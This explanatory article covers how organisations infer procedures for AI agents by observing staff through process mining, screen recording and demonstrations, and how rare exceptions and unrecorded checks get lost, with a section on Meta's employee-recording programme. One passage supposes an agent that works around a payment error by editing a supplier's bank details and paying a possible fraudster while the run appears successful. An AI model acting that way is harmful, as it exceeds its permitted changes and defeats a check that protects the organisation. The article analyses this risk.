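# Observing human work to find tasks for AI agents, and the risks of acting on what is observed

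## What it means to observe work in order to automate it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions in software to complete a task. An organisation that wants to hand office work to an agent first needs a description of the work, and observation is one way to get it. Staff or consultants study the records in business systems, or record what employees do on their screens, and turn the steps they find into instructions. The result is called an inferred procedure because it is derived from observed behaviour, not written by anyone responsible for the work. Observation is attractive because written procedures often differ from daily practice. However, part of the work leaves no trace in a database or on a screen, so the agent will act on an incomplete description.

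### Work as described and work as done

Ergonomics distinguishes work-as-imagined from work-as-done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, defines the first as the assumptions people hold about how they or others should work, and the second as what someone actually does, in one case or routinely. He traces the distinction to French ergonomists writing in 1955. People who write procedures usually sit away from the job and lack current knowledge of it, so they have to imagine the working conditions as well as the steps. Hollnagel does not want managers to force practice to match the procedure, and he does not think rewriting the procedure to match practice would solve the problem, because practice keeps changing. Ashraf (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, adds that analysts who study only failures overlook the adaptations that make normal work succeed, which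 is a reason to watch ordinary days too.

The best-known office case is in *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983), which draws on conversations Suchman recorded in the accounting office of a large corporation in the summer of 1979. The office had a seven-step procedure. In outline, procurement issues a purchase order, the receiving department marks off the goods, a clerk matches the supplier's invoice against both documents and audits it, and the office pays and files the papers. Then a past-due invoice arrived for two items of an eight-item order whose purchase order was missing. The receiving document listed all eight items as delivered, but the paid file covered only two, neither of them on the new invoice. Six items therefore appeared to be unpaid, yet the supplier said this invoice was the last. The clerk and her supervisor searched the files until the clerk noticed that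 one paid invoice was page two of two, and that its tax did not fit the single item listed there. Page one, which had billed four more items, was missing. The supervisor told her to phone the supplier and ask for it.

None of this is in the seven steps. The office's practice in such a case was to pay as though the file were complete and fill in the missing documents afterwards. Someone trying to learn the job from its records could therefore easily take the completed file for a routine payment. Suchman concluded that the "smooth flow" of a procedure is something staff work towards, and that they construct the orderly record themselves. Suchman presented this as a preliminary study of one episode, so it shows how such repairs can disappear from the record but not how common they are.

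People's accounts of their own work can be inaccurate and incomplete. Suchman distrusted interviews because they yield reconstructions, and *Types of Work, an Explainer* calls what people report about their jobs work-as-disclosed, since it may match neither the rules nor the practice. A small study of surgeons, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), measured how much experts leave out. Researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway. The experts omitted on average 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps on a reference list. Structured questioning raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%. The percentages are rough because the study had only three experts and five decision steps, and they may not apply to office tasks such as paying an invoice. Still, it is discouraging that experts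 left out a third of the steps even after prompting.

When a written procedure leaves out details, a new employee can ask a colleague. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues that decades of writing on organisational knowledge assumed a reader like this, who can interpret ambiguity and fill gaps. It also argues that agents cannot ask for clarification, which is too strong because developers can build agents that ask. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a written procedure for gaps and asks a person about them. In its example, an expense rule with a $250 threshold, the questions are whether an expense of exactly $250 needs approval and where the agent can find the manager's address.

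The same researchers measured what happens to the answers, using skills, which are saved instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A person corrected each skill, and the system then tried to regenerate an equivalent one. On eight workflows, the success rate rose from 12% to 58% when the researchers kept the contextual knowledge in a separate document and changed the grading to accept differences that the document explained. Part of the gain may therefore come from the change in grading, and about two in five skills still failed.

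An observer can ask about information that is visibly missing from a record, but often the record contains a wrong answer instead. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on the data of a fictional company. One question asked what service credit the company owed a customer. The contract field held 0, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen, and the correct answer was 15%. Across eight questions of this type, the best agent answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models managed at most 6 of 24. These agents could search the call transcript, but a better model does not help if nobody records the call.

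### Three ways to observe

Process mining reconstructs and checks processes using the event logs that business systems keep. An event log is a table of recorded steps, each with a case identifier, an activity name and a time. A case is one run of the process, such as the handling of one invoice, and a variant is an order of steps that one or more cases followed. Microsoft's *What is Process Mining?* lists three uses, which are discovering a process model from the log alone, conformance checking (comparing what happened in a case with what a model allows), and improving an existing model. Microsoft also promises managers a "fully objective" view. That description is fair for the entries themselves, but people make many of them, and Suchman's clerks made some of theirs after the fact.

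Task mining finds tasks and their steps from recordings of what people do on their computers. IBM's *What is task mining?* lists keystrokes, mouse clicks, data entries and screenshots among the data it uses. Analysts look in the recordings for routines, which are recurring sequences of user actions that may be automatable. The time-ordered record of one work session is called a trace, as is the record of one case in an event log. IBM warns that task mining can miss the larger process around a task, and recommends combining it with process mining.

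In a demonstration, a person performs a task specifically to have it recorded, often explaining it aloud. Software may capture the same clicks as in task mining, but task mining collects many people's ordinary work, including mistakes and interruptions, while a demonstration is a single run that someone chose and probably tidied up. This makes it similar to an interview. The commentary can supply reasons that the clicks do not show, but the demonstration leaves out any cases the person did not think of.

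### An invented example: 1,000 invoices a month

The following department is invented, and so are all its figures. It handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month.

| Invoices a month | What happens in the invented department |
|---|---|
| 720 | The invoice matches the order and the department pays it |
| 150 | The price differs from the order and the invoice goes to the buyer |
| 80 | The invoice lacks a purchase order |
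| 50 | The invoice follows one of 23 rare variants |

If each of the three large groups follows a single order of steps, the log contains 26 variants. Of these, 23 are rare. Together they account for 5% of the invoices, and 14 of them occur only once in the month. Some of the 23 will be mistakes or accidents of timing. Others are exceptions, which are cases that need different handling. An exception that the inferred procedure does not cover is called an unmodelled exception.

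In one rare variant, with six cases, an invoice arrives with new bank account details for the supplier. The clerk phones the supplier to confirm the change, but no system records the call. The clerk then updates the supplier's record and releases the payment.

Each method of observation fails here for a different reason. The event log contains the change of bank details, so an analyst can find the variant, but it records nothing between the arrival of the invoice and the update. A screen recording shows an idle stretch at that point, which is indistinguishable from a break. A clerk who agrees to demonstrate how to process an invoice will most likely pick one of the 720.

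### From the stopwatch to the recorded demonstration

Managers observed work in order to prescribe it long before computers. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, first published in 1911, Taylor (1919) set out the method of time study. The analyst finds 10 or 15 especially skilful workers, preferably in different establishments, breaks their work into elementary motions, times each one with a stopwatch, discards the slow and useless movements, and joins the quickest remaining ones into a single series. Much of this survives in software that looks for bottlenecks and unproductive variants. The main hazard also survives, which is that a necessary step can look useless. For example, a time study could count a phone call to check a supplier's new account as wasted time because the supplier nearly always confirms it, even though the call matters in the rare case when the supplier does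 not.

Office computing inherited the idea that work consists of prescribed steps, and Suchman protested against this idea in her paper. Process mining later came out of university research and let analysts compare the prescribed steps with recorded ones. Robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats fixed, scripted steps in user interfaces, let them act on the result. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) traces RPA to macros and to screen scrapers that replayed a user's exact mouse movements. Because RPA works through the interface, a department can automate a job without altering the underlying systems, and staff outside IT can build the robots. Task mining comes just before RPA and finds the routines that RPA then performs.

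RPA works poorly when the next step depends on a judgement. *ProAgent* (2023) proposed letting language models make such decisions and called the approach agentic process automation. Later products learn from demonstrations. Anthropic's browser agent gained a function for recording workflows on 18 December 2025, according to *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). OpenAI released a similar function for its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to *Record and Replay* (2026). *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) reported on 21 July that Anthropic's desktop app could now learn from a narrated screen recording. These products can draft a skill from a single demonstration.

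### Scripts that stop and agents that improvise

An RPA script has instructions only for the screens its author foresaw. When a button is missing or a field holds something unexpected, the script usually stops, and a person has to look at the case. This is inconvenient, but it also provides an unintended and imperfect safeguard. *UFO2* (2025) points out that a relabelled menu or a reordered button can break a script without anyone noticing.

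An agent has a goal and works out each action from what is on the screen. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) gave a script and an agent the same real job, downloading breast examination reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal. Each did the job twice, a week apart. The script was right in 98.90% of its decisions and the agent in 96.49%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients were the same. The script also made errors, some of them silent, because it assumed that the largest frame on a page held the report. The comparison favours scripts in two respects. The portal's layout did not change during the test, so the agent's ability to adapt gave it no advantage, and the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small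 model much less capable than those of late 2026.

The researchers told the agent to work around technical error messages from the interface, which matters more here than the scores. This instruction is sensible when a browser tab has lost focus. But suppose the payment screen in the invented department rejects an invoice because its bank account differs from the one on file. A script written for the 720 ordinary invoices would stop there, and a clerk would phone to check. An agent told to get the invoice paid and allowed to edit supplier records could enter the new account and continue. It might pay a fraudster, and the run would still look like a success.

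Buyers will not always have to choose between RPA and agents. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes established RPA platforms that now offer building blocks that call an agent, so a single workflow can combine scripted steps, which can halt when something unexpected happens, with agent steps, which can improvise.

### From observation to action

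Seven steps lead from the clerk's desk to an agent with access to the payment system, and something can drop out at each.

1. Someone decides what to record. Phone calls, conversations and paper fall outside most recordings, along with the reasons for what people do.
2. An analyst sorts the events into cases and variants. The 23 rare variants clutter the diagram, and it is tempting to filter them out.
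3. A person or a model writes the procedure. Liao (2026), in *Work2Skill*, notes that reuse requires separating the rules of a workflow from the details of one task. A writer who gets this wrong turns one clerk's habit into a rule, or loses the condition under which a step applies.
4. A manager chooses which task to hand over. Counts of cases and minutes favour the common work, and they contain no measure of harm: the bank account changes are 0.6% of the invented department's invoices.
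5. Testers try the procedure out. They need a task contract, a statement of the task's starting state, required end state, permitted changes and forbidden changes. They should also measure atomicity, the share of runs that either complete correctly or fail without leaving unintended changes. If they draw the contract and the test cases from the same log as the procedure, the phone call is missing from all three.
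6. The agent starts work. The clerk no longer sees each invoice, and with her goes the chance that somebody finds one of them odd.
7. People supervise the agent while the work changes around it. Nakayama and colleagues found that corrections made directly in a skill get lost when developers regenerate it from a revised procedure. A clerk may have had the phone call added by hand in March, and an update in June can take it out again.

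## Reconstructing a process from system records

In process mining, the analyst first decides what to treat as a case. The analyst then extracts and cleans the events, counts how often each activity directly follows another, builds a model from the counts and checks it against the log. Software does most of the counting and building. The earlier decisions take people much longer, and a mistake in them affects every later result.

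### Choosing what counts as a case

In purchasing, a case could be an order, one line of an order, an invoice or a supplier, and a single event may concern several of these. Most tools accept only one case identifier per event, so the analyst has to choose one. In *Process Mining*, the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst describes three distortions that this choice can cause.

An event disappears from the log if it refers to no object of the chosen type. For example, if a system files a change of bank details under the supplier's number alone, a log that uses invoices as cases will not contain it. (This doesn't happen in the invented department because its system also stores the invoice number.) An event that refers to several objects appears once for each, so one payment run that settles 40 invoices becomes 40 payments. The log can also combine separate pieces of work. If the supplier is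 the case, and a clerk receives two invoices from one supplier before paying both, the log shows a single process in which each step happened twice. The software then draws loops that no invoice went through.

### Extracting and cleaning the events

Events are scattered across many tables, and sometimes across systems that use different identifiers for the same invoice. Van der Aalst estimates that extracting and cleaning the data takes up to 80% of the time when an organisation starts process mining.

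Timestamps need particular care because they determine the order of the steps. In a widely used log from a Dutch academic hospital, 85% of events have the same timestamp as the previous event, since the system stored only a date for many of them. Three events with the same timestamp have six possible orders, and the one in the log may only reflect how the database stored the rows. Batch processing can also make steps appear in the wrong order. If a system posts the day's deliveries at midnight, an invoice that a clerk entered at noon seems to come before the delivery it covers.

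Cleaning can itself remove real work, if an analyst mistakes an unusual case for bad data.

### Counting which step follows which

The small log below comes from the invented department. It contains the three common variants and the one with new bank details, and leaves out the other 44 rare cases.

| Invoices | Steps in order |
|---|---|
| 720 | receive, match, pay |
| 150 | receive, match, ask buyer, pay |
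| 80 | receive, request order, match, pay |
| 6 | receive, match, change bank details, pay |

A directly-follows graph has one node for each activity. An arrow runs from one activity to another if the second comes straight after the first in at least one case, and the number on the arrow is how often that happened. Going through the four variants gives these arrows:

| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
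| receive | match | 720 + 150 + 6 = 876 |
| receive | request order | 80 |
| request order | match | 80 |
| match | pay | 720 + 80 = 800 |
| match | ask buyer | 150 |
| match | change bank details | 6 |
| ask buyer | pay | 150 |
| change bank details | pay | 6 |

The counts should balance. Clerks matched 956 invoices, the arrows into "match" add up to 956, and so do the arrows out of it.

The graph keeps only pairs of neighbouring steps, so it loses the history of each case. Its arrows lead from "receive" to "request order", "match", "ask buyer" and "pay", although none of the 956 invoices took that path. The problem gets worse when steps can happen in either order. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) shows part of a company's log covering two purchases. The goods arrived before the invoice in one and after it in the other, and the company paid for each only once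 it had both. In the graph of this log, however, arrows run both ways between "receive goods" and "receive invoice", and each step has its own arrow to "pay invoice". A path through the graph can therefore go from invoice to payment without any goods arriving, or loop endlessly between goods and invoice. An agent given these arrows as instructions would be allowed to pay for undelivered goods.

### Building a model with the inductive miner

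Other algorithms can represent steps that happen in either order. Van der Aalst, in *Foundations of Process Discovery*, works through one of them, the inductive miner. It starts from the directly-follows graph and looks for a way to divide the activities into groups, which he calls a cut. It tries four kinds of cut in turn:

1. In a choice, no arrow runs between the groups.
2. In a sequence, arrows lead from earlier groups to later ones and no path leads back.
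3. In a parallel cut, arrows run in both directions between every activity in one group and every activity in the others. Each group must also contain an activity that can start a case and one that can end it.
4. In a loop, one group contains all the starting and ending activities, and the other groups only lead from its end back to its start.

After finding a cut, the algorithm splits the log along it and repeats the search on each smaller log until each contains a single activity.

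The invoice log has no choice cut, because arrows connect all its activities. It has a sequence cut with five groups: "receive", "request order", "match", "ask buyer" together with "change bank details", and "pay". In the smaller log for "request order", 80 cases contain the step and 876 are empty, so the step becomes optional. In the log for the fourth group, 150 cases contain "ask buyer", six contain "change bank details" and 800 are empty, so the model allows one of the two steps or neither. The finished model has this sequence: receive the invoice, optionally request an order, match, ask the buyer or change the bank details or do neither, and pay.

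For the two purchase orders, the algorithm finds a parallel cut between goods and invoice. The resulting model requires both to arrive before payment, in either order, so it no longer allows payment for undelivered goods.

The basic inductive miner guarantees that its model can reproduce every case in the log. If no cut fits, it can fall back on a block that allows the remaining activities in any order, any number of times. The model can then still reproduce every case, but it also allows almost any other sequence of those activities. The guarantee doesn't cover steps missing from the log, so a model can reproduce all six bank account changes and still lack the clerk's unrecorded phone call to the supplier.

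### Four measures of a model

Process-mining researchers judge a model on four qualities.

- Fitness is the share of the recorded behaviour that the model allows. Some authors call it recall.
- Precision is the share of the behaviour allowed by the model that actually occurred.
- Generalisation is the probability that the model will fit new cases from the same process.
- Simplicity concerns how easily people can understand the model, and analysts often measure it by the number of nodes and arrows.

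Improving one of these can worsen another. A model with only the route "receive, match, pay" is simple and precise, but it fits 720 of the 956 invoices, or 75%. A list of the four observed orders has perfect fitness and precision, but it won't fit any invoice that follows a new order next month. A model that allows every order fits every invoice but is useless as a procedure.

The inductive miner's model of the invoice log allows six sequences of steps, of which four occurred. Its fitness is 100%, and its precision is four in six by a simple count of sequences. In the two that did not occur, the invoice lacks a purchase order. In one, the clerk then asks the buyer about the price, which seems a sensible generalisation. In the other, the clerk changes the supplier's bank details and pays. The department might well forbid that, but the log contains no evidence either way.

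Van der Aalst traces this difficulty to the lack of negative examples, since a log doesn't show what must not happen. A log is also only a sample. In his example, a die is thrown ten times and an odd number happens to follow every even one. An algorithm that treated this sample as the whole process would infer that an odd number always follows an even one.

### Checking a case against the model

Conformance checking by alignment pairs the recorded steps of a case with a complete path through the model. The software chooses the path that leaves the fewest steps without a partner. Suppose the analyst has built a model from the three common variants alone, and checks an invoice with new bank details against it:

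| Recorded case | receive | match | change bank details | pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest path in the model | receive | match | (no step) | pay |

The alignment has one unmatched step, a recorded action that the model does not allow. This shows where the case departs from the model but not why. The result is the same whether or not the clerk phoned the supplier first. If a manager adds the call to the model as a required step, the software reports it as skipped in all six cases, including those in which the clerk made it.

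Sometimes several alignments are equally good. If the record shows "receive, pay, match", the payment may have come too early or the matching too late, and either explanation leaves two steps unmatched. Alignments can also be too slow for large logs. An older and faster method, token-based replay, moves markers through the model as the case proceeds and counts how many are missing or left over. However, it does not always produce a valid path, and people find its results harder to interpret. Either method can later be used to compare an agent's recorded actions with its procedure.

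### What a frequency filter removes

A graph of every recorded variant is often unreadable, so most tools have sliders that hide rare behaviour. In the invented department, the most common variant covers 72% of the 1,000 invoices, the top two cover 87% and the top three cover 95%. A filter set to keep 95% of cases therefore removes all 23 rare variants. The model built from the remaining cases has no step for changing bank details, even though its fitness on the full log is at least 95%.

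This is variant filtering, which deletes whole cases. An activity filter deletes rare activities but keeps the cases. If it removes "change bank details" from the small log, the six invoices become "receive, match, pay" and join the 720 ordinary ones. For anyone looking for exceptions, this is worse than deleting the six invoices, because the log still has all 956 and nothing seems to be missing. An arrow filter changes only the graph. With a threshold of ten, it cuts both arrows at "change bank details" and can leave the activity unconnected, which a reader might notice.

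The order of filtering matters too. In one of van der Aalst's examples, with 16 cases, filtering activities first leaves all 16 with two steps each. Filtering variants first, with the same thresholds, leaves ten cases with no steps. He recommends starting with activities, although the algorithm in his 2019 paper starts with variants.

Some tools deleted activities from the finished graph without recalculating it. Van der Aalst tested this in 2019 with 1,000 artificial cases. In half of them, step *b* came between *a* and *c*, and the sequence took two days; in the other half, *c* directly followed *a* after ten days. With *b* removed, *c* should follow *a* in all 1,000 cases, after an average of six days. Without recalculation, the graph showed 500 cases and an average of ten days. He also simulated 10,000 cases of a known process and simplified the graphs as far as two commercial tools,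 Disco and Celonis, allowed. The tools produced different graphs, and both gave 1.5 days for an interval that averaged 3.5. Newer versions may behave differently, but the experiment is easy to repeat.

Filters inside discovery algorithms also have limits. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) discusses "chaotic" activities, which can occur at any point in a case. When such an activity falls between two steps that normally follow each other, the version of the inductive miner that filters out rare behaviour can drop the arrows to and from the activity without restoring the arrow between the two steps. In an office, adding a note to a file could have this effect.

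### A real purchasing log

The International Conference on Process Mining hosts a yearly competition to analyse a real log. Its *BPI Challenge 2019* (2019) used purchasing records from a Netherlands-based multinational that makes paints and coatings. The log has 251,734 cases, 1,595,923 events, 42 activities and 627 users, 20 of them automated processes.

A case in this log is one line of a purchase order, which makes invoice handling awkward to automate because a single line can have many invoices. One line for rent has 12 goods receipts and 12 invoices, and some lines for logistics have hundreds of receipts. Khayatbashi, Hartig and Jalali (2023) converted the data into an object-centric log, *BPI Challenge 2019 (OCEL)*, in which an event can refer to any number of objects. The published data also leave out the workflow for approving orders and invoices, so a procedure derived from the data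 would lack those approvals.

Two of the competing teams counted the variants. *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling* (Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues, 2019) reports 11,973 in the whole log, or one for every 21 cases. *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay* (Porter, Masse and colleagues, 2019) gives separate counts for the company's four ways of checking a purchase.

| What the company compares | Cases | Variants (Gutermuth and colleagues) | Variants (Porter and colleagues) |
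|---|---|---|---|
| Order, delivery and invoice; invoice must come after delivery | 15,182 | 4,228 | 5,297 |
| Order, delivery and invoice; invoice may come first | 221,010 | 7,832 | 8,591 |
| Order and invoice | 1,044 | 148 | 144 |
| Order and delivery (consignment) | 14,498 | 281 | 301 |

Porter and colleagues dropped 271 cases with implausible dates. They also grouped cases into one variant when the only difference was how often an event repeated at the same moment. Both choices should lower the variant counts, yet their counts are higher in three of the four rows. The teams may have ordered simultaneous events differently. Whatever the reason, a variant count depends partly on the analyst's method.

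A process can produce many variants without any exceptions. Van der Aalst's simulated process had only seven activities and followed its model exactly, but it produced 1,159 variants because three branches ran in parallel.

The dates in the purchasing log run from January 1948 to April 2020, although ICPM published it in January 2019. The timestamps in two published copies differ by five or six hours. If two systems feeding one log differed by that much, an invoice could appear to precede its own order. Porter and colleagues also found 54,582 unfinished cases, about 22% of those they kept. An analyst who leaves these in will count ordinary purchases that are still in progress as rare variants and get a model in which a purchase can end before payment.

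Porter and colleagues then compared the finished cases with rules they had written by hand. Of the cases where the invoice may come first, 96.8% complied, but only 43.7% of service cases did. More than half of the service cases contained an amount that did not match the order amount and was often close to a multiple of it. The team suspected that staff were confusing unit prices with totals, or that the software was converting service records wrongly. The low compliance rate may therefore reflect how the company records services more than how it buys them.

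A frequency filter removes far more from some logs than from others. *An empirical investigation of different classifiers, encoding and ensemble schemes* (2020) reports that two variants cover 80% of cases in a log of road-traffic fines, while a log from the 2013 competition needs 767. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) reports 753 cases and 752 variants in a 2015 competition log, so almost nothing in it is common enough to keep. *A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling* (2024) removed infrequent traces from a version of that log before testing discovery algorithms on it. The paper's list of datasets shows eight cases left, although its text gives 44 as the smallest number in any log. Either way, the test shows little about how the algorithms handle the original process.

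### Language models as analysts

Analysts can also give parts of this work to language models. Berti, Maatallah and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Thinking Process Mining in the AI-Based Agents Era*, describe two existing approaches. A model can comment on a text summary of the log, or write code that runs on the log itself. They propose combining the two in a chain of agents, where conventional software computes the graph and the variants, one agent interprets each, and another merges the answers.

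There is good reason to use both the list of variants and the directly-follows graph. If a company pays an invoice twice, with other steps in between, the double payment is visible in the list but not in the graph. Even a more capable model could not detect it from the graph alone.

The paper demonstrates such workflows but does not measure how often they are wrong. In one example, an agent lists possible causes of a problem and a second agent, running on the same language model, gives each a confidence score from 1 to 10. That score is also model output, so it cannot be used as an error rate. The models are also old, and one example used Qwen 2.0 72B, which is far behind the models of late 2026. A department that wants an error rate for a current model could test it the way van der Aalst tested Disco and Celonis, by simulating a log from a known process and comparing the analysis with that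 process. The simulation should include a few rare variants, because a model that described only the three common ones would still be correct for 95% of the invoices.

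## Recording what people do on their screens

An event log might show that a clerk matched an invoice at 10:02 and paid it at 10:15, but not how she compared the documents or that she looked up the supplier in her own spreadsheet. A screen recording can show some of what she did in between. Unless someone plans it carefully, it will also capture her password, her private messages and a colleague's sick note. If she objects to the recording, she may work differently while it runs.

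### What to capture

Recording software collects up to four kinds of data, often together.

| Kind of data | What it reveals | What it misses | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the screen | Everything on display, including text the worker reads without clicking | Phone calls, paper and reasons | The worker and anyone whose message or file appears on the screen |
| Screenshots | The screen at particular moments | Whatever happens between two shots | The same people as video, in fewer images |
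| Input events: clicks, keystrokes, pointer movements | The exact order and timing of actions | What the screen showed at the time | Mainly the worker, who types passwords and private messages on the same keyboard |
| Accessibility data: the names and contents of buttons and fields, which programs supply for screen readers | Which control the worker used and what the field held | Programs that draw their own controls, or run through a remote desktop, often supply little | The people whose details fill the fields, such as suppliers |

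Software that takes a screenshot every 30 seconds has a one in ten chance of capturing a warning that stays up for three seconds. Taking a screenshot at every click captures more of these warnings, but still misses what someone reads while scrolling through a document.

Accessibility data come closest to the steps of a written procedure because they identify buttons and fields by name. An instruction such as "Press Release payment" still makes sense after someone moves the button, unlike a pair of screen coordinates. The invented department could collect accessibility data from its finance system and add screenshots only where a program supplies no names. Video is more intrusive, but it is justified for short sessions in which clerks compare documents by eye.

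The next choice is when to record. Continuous recording captures rare cases, but also everything else the worker does on her screen that day. If she starts each recording herself, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, she can close her private messages first, but she also chooses which case to record, as in any demonstration. A compromise is a rolling buffer, where the software keeps the last 20 minutes on the worker's own computer and discards them unless she presses "save". She can then keep the recording of an invoice that turned out to be unusual halfway through.

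An employer can also limit recording to a list of applications. A short list protects people's privacy but misses work done in other applications. In the invented department, clerks settle the 150 price differences with buyers partly by email, so if email is not on the list, the record of each of those cases will be incomplete. The software could record that a clerk spent four minutes in her email program without recording what she read or wrote. An analyst can then ask her what she did in that time.

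### How long to record, and whom

Suppose the invented department has five clerks, who each handle about ten invoices a day. If rare cases arrive at random and are spread evenly among the clerks, the chance of recording at least one case of a variant is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the variant's share of invoices and *n* is the number of invoices recorded. For the change of bank details, *p* is 0.006, and for a variant that occurs once a month, it is 0.001.

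| Recording | Invoices | Chance of catching a change of bank details | Chance of catching a given once-a-month variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk for a week | 50 | 26% | 5% |
| Five clerks for two weeks | 500 | 95% | 39% |
| Five clerks for three months | 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Two weeks of recording would probably catch only five or six of the 14 variants that occurred once in the month. Three months would catch most of them, but would produce about 2,100 hours of recordings if each clerk works seven hours a day.

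The department can get most of the same material from far less recording because its event log already lists the rare cases and who handled them. It could ask each clerk to record only the rare kinds of invoice and a few ordinary ones. At 20 minutes each, the 50 rare invoices a month would produce 50 hours of recordings over three months.

Who is recorded matters as much as how long they are recorded. If the department sends every change of bank details to its most experienced clerk, recording the other four clerks for a year will not capture any of those changes. Asking for volunteers is fairer than ordering people to take part, but the volunteers may be the clerks who have the least to hide because they follow the official procedure most closely.

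### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on the computers of its US-based employees under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta said it wanted to give its AI models real examples of how people use computers, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

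When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Gmail was on the list of approved applications, and he suggested that concerned employees avoid checking personal email at work. In the same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off a tenth of its workforce, about 8,000 people.

The programme was broader than this description. On 29 May Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that it drew on more than 200 applications and websites. According to an internal question-and-answer document, the software would capture emails and direct messages sent to US staff from anywhere in the world. Some employees complained that the software had used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

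One employee analysed the software's log files with the help of Anthropic's Claude. She concluded that the software also had access to code changes, visited web addresses, clipboard contents and computers' sleep and wake times, and that Meta stored the data unencrypted. She believed this was enough for "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Colleagues replicated her analysis, but Meta called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" and did not answer questions about particular claims. Her post later disappeared, and Meta would not say whether it had removed it.

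A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the focus was on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. That may well be the purpose, but a tool can serve it and still collect content. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged this when he told staff that content was "sort of stripped out as much as is possible", DIGIT reported. He also said that no humans were reviewing the data.

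More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to end the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which drew on reporting by Business Insider. They feared the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared the data would help to replace them. Meta made some concessions in a memo of 2 June. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to Paul's *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026). Meta also wrote in the memo, according to heise's *After protests*, that the software would summarise activity instead of storing the exact words people typed, and that only a few engineers could access the raw data.

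That last assurance failed within weeks. An employee found that everyone at Meta could open data from the programme, and filed a high-priority incident report. Outlook Business reported that Meta discovered the flaw on 18 June and that its first fix did not work. The company announced a pause on 22 June, although a source told Paul and Singh of Reuters that the tool was still recording that afternoon. Internal documents listed the exposed material as "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people & performance data", as well as sensitivity ratings, which shows that private content had got through whatever filtering was in place. Meta had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the material.

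In mid-September Business Standard reported that Meta had suspended the programme but not cancelled it, and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta declined to tell Reuters how much data it was collecting, and it has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them. If it has, deleting someone's recordings will not remove that person's data from the model.

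The invented department would need to record far less than Meta. Meta wanted examples of computer use in general, so almost any application was relevant, but someone studying how clerks pay invoices doesn't need recordings from 200 applications.

### Employers' reasons and workers' objections

Meta's main argument was that models need examples of real computer use and that these are scarce. Alexandr Wang, who later took charge of Meta's superintelligence team, made the same point in 2024 while running the data company Scale AI. In an interview that Platformer quotes, he said that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere". A department that only wants a procedure has reason to record screens because its business systems store too few of the steps, and experienced staff leave out many of the others when asked to describe their work.

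Many employers already record staff for other purposes, and workers judge new recording tools by what they know of the existing ones. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a pharmacist whose employer timed her calls and appointments and asked in evaluations why she took so long with each patient. The report gives only her account, in which many of the patients had chronic conditions and some needed interpreters. It also cites an investigation by three American universities, which found that some common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. However, Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says in the report that many employers use such tools openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them.

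A coalition of research and labour groups published *Bossware Comes To California* in October 2026, based partly on the experiences of 25 workers. Twenty-five accounts gathered by campaigners cannot show how common abuses are. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, summarises the coalition's demands, including a right to know when and how an employer monitors people and a right to see and correct the data. Letting workers correct the data would also help an employer that plans to turn it into a procedure, because a clerk can see when a recording gives a false picture of her work.

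Privacy controls do less to ease the fear of being replaced. A clerk might trust the encryption and still see no reason to help build an agent that does her job. Meta announced its programme and its layoffs at almost the same time, so it could not reasonably expect its staff to consider them separately.

### How recording changes what people do

People follow rules more closely when they know someone is watching. In a 2014 study at a Canadian hospital, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic counters to track soap and hand-rub dispensers, and found that staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Recording software that runs all day may have a weaker effect, since people can get used to it. But in the first days, at least, an analyst should expect clerks to do more checks and take fewer shortcuts than usual.

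People who know they are being watched also hide methods that work. In a study published in 2012, the management researcher Ethan Bernstein placed students as workers on the production lines of a Chinese mobile-phone factory. The students found that workers knew faster ways of assembling phones but switched to the official method when managers came by. When Bernstein had curtains put up around some lines, their output rose by 10 to 15%. A recording made in full view of managers would have captured the slower method. In an office, a clerk might keep a spreadsheet of supplier contacts against company policy and use it to catch errors. If she closes it while the recorder is on, the procedure inferred from the recording will leave out that check.

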